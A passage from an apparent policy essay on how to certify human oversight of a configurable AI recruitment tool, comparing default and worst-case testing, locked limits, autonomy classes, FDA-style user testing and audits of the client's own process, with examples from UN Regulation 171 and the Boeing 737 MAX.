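| Certify the client's process and monitor use | The client's procedures and records | The client looks for failures and responds to them | Companies hold certificates for managing AI in general, not for effective oversight |

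### The default and the weakest configuration

Certifying the default configuration is the cheapest way to include a test with people. The provider would report a detection rate of 60%, which might be about right for clients who never change the settings. Many users do keep the default, which is why Anthropic could move so many developers to auto mode by changing a default. But the logistics company catches only 30% of its wrong rejections and the call centre catches none, and both could show applicants the same declaration. A provider could also exploit the approach by shipping a strict default that it expects most clients to loosen.

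Engineers often deal with variation by testing the worst case. A bridge that holds the heaviest permitted lorry will hold a car, so nobody needs to test it with cars. If the provider could find the configuration in which recruiters do worst, a single study of it would show the minimum performance to expect in all the others.

The weakest configuration is hard to identify. Recruiters at the large retailer have the lowest detection rate on the files they review, at 40%, but the logistics company catches the smallest share of all its wrong rejections among the clients that review any, because half of those rejections never reach a recruiter. Which configuration is weaker also depends on how tired recruiters get, so more review does not always mean better oversight. Reviewing all 700 rejections catches more errors than reviewing the closest 200 only if the detection rate stays above 30% (21 out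 of 70). If it dropped to 25% on a busy day, the retailer, which reviews every rejection, would have the weaker oversight.

The weakest case depends on people and workloads as well as settings. A client might give the reviews to a trainee, or allow only ten seconds for each. To include such conditions in the configuration, the provider can state a maximum workload and minimum training in its instructions and test at those limits. The guarantee then holds only for clients that stay within the limits, and the provider cannot see whether a client keeps to the workload.

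The call centre reviews nothing, so there is no human performance to measure. As long as the tool permits this setting, its weakest configuration has no effective oversight of individual rejections. The provider would have to remove the setting before it could certify the weakest remaining configuration.

### Locked limits

The provider could do this with a locked limit that prevents the tool from sending a rejection until a recruiter has opened the application, whatever settings the client chooses. Automated tests can easily check this limit across thousands of combinations of settings by trying to send a rejection for an unopened application and confirming that the tool blocks it.

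UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, applies a similar idea to driver control assistance systems, its term for partial driving automation that the driver must supervise. The car must monitor whether the driver is engaged and warn the driver if not. The regulation sets time limits for these warnings and requires them to escalate if the driver doesn't respond. The manufacturer must show the approval authority its safety analysis and put the car through tests on a track and on public roads. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor how the system performs in use and report to the authority. The regulation, which combines fixed limits with this later monitoring, is the closest thing to a working model for certifying human oversight of a machine.

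The monitoring is needed because a limit can guarantee that people take a required action, but not that they pay attention. An assessor who has confirmed that the limit works still doesn't know what people do once it has stopped them. A recruiter can open an application for one second and confirm the rejection, just as brief glances at the road satisfied the Ford's software before the San Antonio crash.

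Limits can also depend on an optional feature. Boeing designed the 737 MAX to warn pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, disagreed. The warning was meant to be standard, but Boeing acknowledged in a May 2019 statement that the software activated it only if the airline had bought an optional display of the sensor readings. Boeing's engineers had discovered this in 2017, within months of the first deliveries, and the company left the correction for a later software update.

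The Lion Air 737 MAX that crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, lacked the optional display and therefore the warning. The Indonesian investigators' final report listed the missing warning as a contributing factor. A sensor on the aircraft was miscalibrated, and a warning reported by crews would have given maintenance staff a clue to the fault. The warning alone would not have stopped the flight-control software, which relied on one sensor, from repeatedly pushing the nose down. The case is still a direct precedent for configurable products, because a test on an aircraft with the optional display would have shown the warning working correctly.

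The recruitment provider could make the same mistake by putting its lock inside an optional review module. A client that didn't buy the module would get the tool without the lock, and a test on the full version would miss the problem. The assessor should test each limit with every optional feature absent, using both the administrator's and the recruiter's accounts. Covering arrays are well suited to choosing which configurations to test.

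### Classes of configuration

A provider could also group configurations that require similar work from people and test each group separately. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five classes of agents based on the user's role.

| Level | User's role | How it might look in recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The recruiter reads the applications and asks the tool for a summary when she wants one |
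| 2 | Collaborator | She and the tool share the screening, and she can edit its work or take over |
| 3 | Consultant | The tool runs the screening and asks for her views, and she can request changes |
| 4 | Approver | The tool screens by itself and asks her only to sign off rejections or resolve problems |
| 5 | Observer | The tool sends rejections by itself, and she can read the log or switch it off |

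Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A developer can build a highly capable agent that still asks before every action. They propose "autonomy certificates", digital documents that state the highest level at which an agent may operate. A certificate would apply to a particular model, with its prompts and tools, in a particular environment. To get one, the developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent stays at or below the stated level. A government agency, a non-profit organisation or a company would check the claim with private tests. If the developer later added a tool or moved the agent to a new environment, it would have to renew the certificate, perhaps through a quicker procedure for minor updates.

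Such a certificate would no longer cover the call centre's tool, because switching off review moves it from level 4 to level 5. The default settings and the large retailer's are both level 4, yet recruiters catch 60% of errors under the default settings and 40% under the retailer's. Roles describe what a person is supposed to do, so a class based only on roles can contain both good and bad oversight. The logistics company's tool operates at level 4 for the 200 rejections closest to the cut-off and at level 5 for the other 500, so no single level describes it.

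The test Feng and colleagues suggest does not close this gap. In an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a standby user helps, at first only by approving or rejecting actions and in later rounds by giving advice or sharing the work. The agent's level depends on the least help it needs to succeed. The test measures how much the agent needs a person, so a user who approved everything could still produce a good result if the agent made few mistakes. Feng and colleagues recognise rubber-stamping as an open problem at level 4. Their "user" can also be another AI agent, so a certificate for human oversight would have to state separately that the approver is a person.

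Narrower classes would work better. The provider might define them by role, daily workload and type of user, and then test people in each. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already asks for part of this for medical devices. In its 2016 guidance on human factors, it recommends that manufacturers test the final design with at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. Groups are distinct if they perform different tasks with the device or differ in ways likely to affect how they use it. Nurses and patients who use the same pump at home would normally count as two groups. The FDA also recommends testing under realistic conditions and giving participants the training that real users would get.

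For the recruitment tool, professional recruiters and shop managers who hire twice a year would probably be distinct groups. With three classes of configuration, the provider would need 90 participants (2 × 3 × 15). That is manageable, but the FDA's minimum of 15 is meant to reveal design problems, such as a button that people misread. It gives only a rough idea of how often people fail, since 15 successes out of 15 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 18%.

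The FDA's approach to modified devices also addresses the problem of retesting. The manufacturer analyses which of the user's tasks the modification affects, directly or indirectly, and uses the risks to decide whether to test again. A recruitment provider could do the same when it adds a setting. If the setting changes how recruiters see rejections, the provider would retest the classes that include reviewing them.

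Classes fail when their boundaries are in the wrong place. If the provider puts workloads of 20 and 200 files a day into one class and tests at 20, the result is no more useful to the client with 200 than a test of the default configuration. Within each class, the provider must still choose between testing a typical configuration and testing the weakest.

### The client's process

The last approach is to examine how the client manages its own choices, since nobody can predict how it will use the tool. An assessor would check who may change the cut-off, whether they have to record a reason, and whether someone rechecks a random sample of rejections afterwards. She could also trace one change from last year's log. If the logistics company raised its cut-off in March, she would examine the sample it rechecked in April, the errors it found and what it did about them.

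This approach could cover settings, staff and workloads that the provider did not anticipate. It guarantees that the client looks for failures, but not that its recruiters catch any particular share of them. Organisations can already obtain certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Buscemi and colleagues note that the standard sets requirements for processes but does not specify how to verify compliance with the AI Act. A client could have an exemplary procedure for approving changes to the cut-off and still approve a bad change.

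Monitoring finds harm only after it has happened. The logistics company wrongly rejects 33 more of every 1,000 applicants than it would under the default settings. If it receives 1,000 applications a month and rechecks a sample each quarter, it will wrongly reject about 100 more people before the first recheck. Some can still get an interview, but by then the company will have filled many of the jobs. A client that changes its settings should therefore recheck before the next scheduled date.

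Small clients see too few errors to learn from. A firm with 60 applicants a year would expect two or three wrong rejections under the default settings. The provider could combine results from hundreds of such firms, as long as it records which settings each one used and which recruiters were new to the job. Larger clients could insert known errors and keep their own figures.

The AI Act supports only part of this approach. Its conformity assessment covers the provider's system, and a client does not have to undergo one merely for using the tool. The provider must have a plan for monitoring the system after sale, and the Omnibus gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for such plans, three months before the duties for recruitment tools begin to apply. But CERRE finds no direct duty for a client to tell the original provider that it has modified a system.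 A provider that wants to know when a client moves the cut-off to 70 or switches off review will have to require notice in the contract or build the tool to report its settings.
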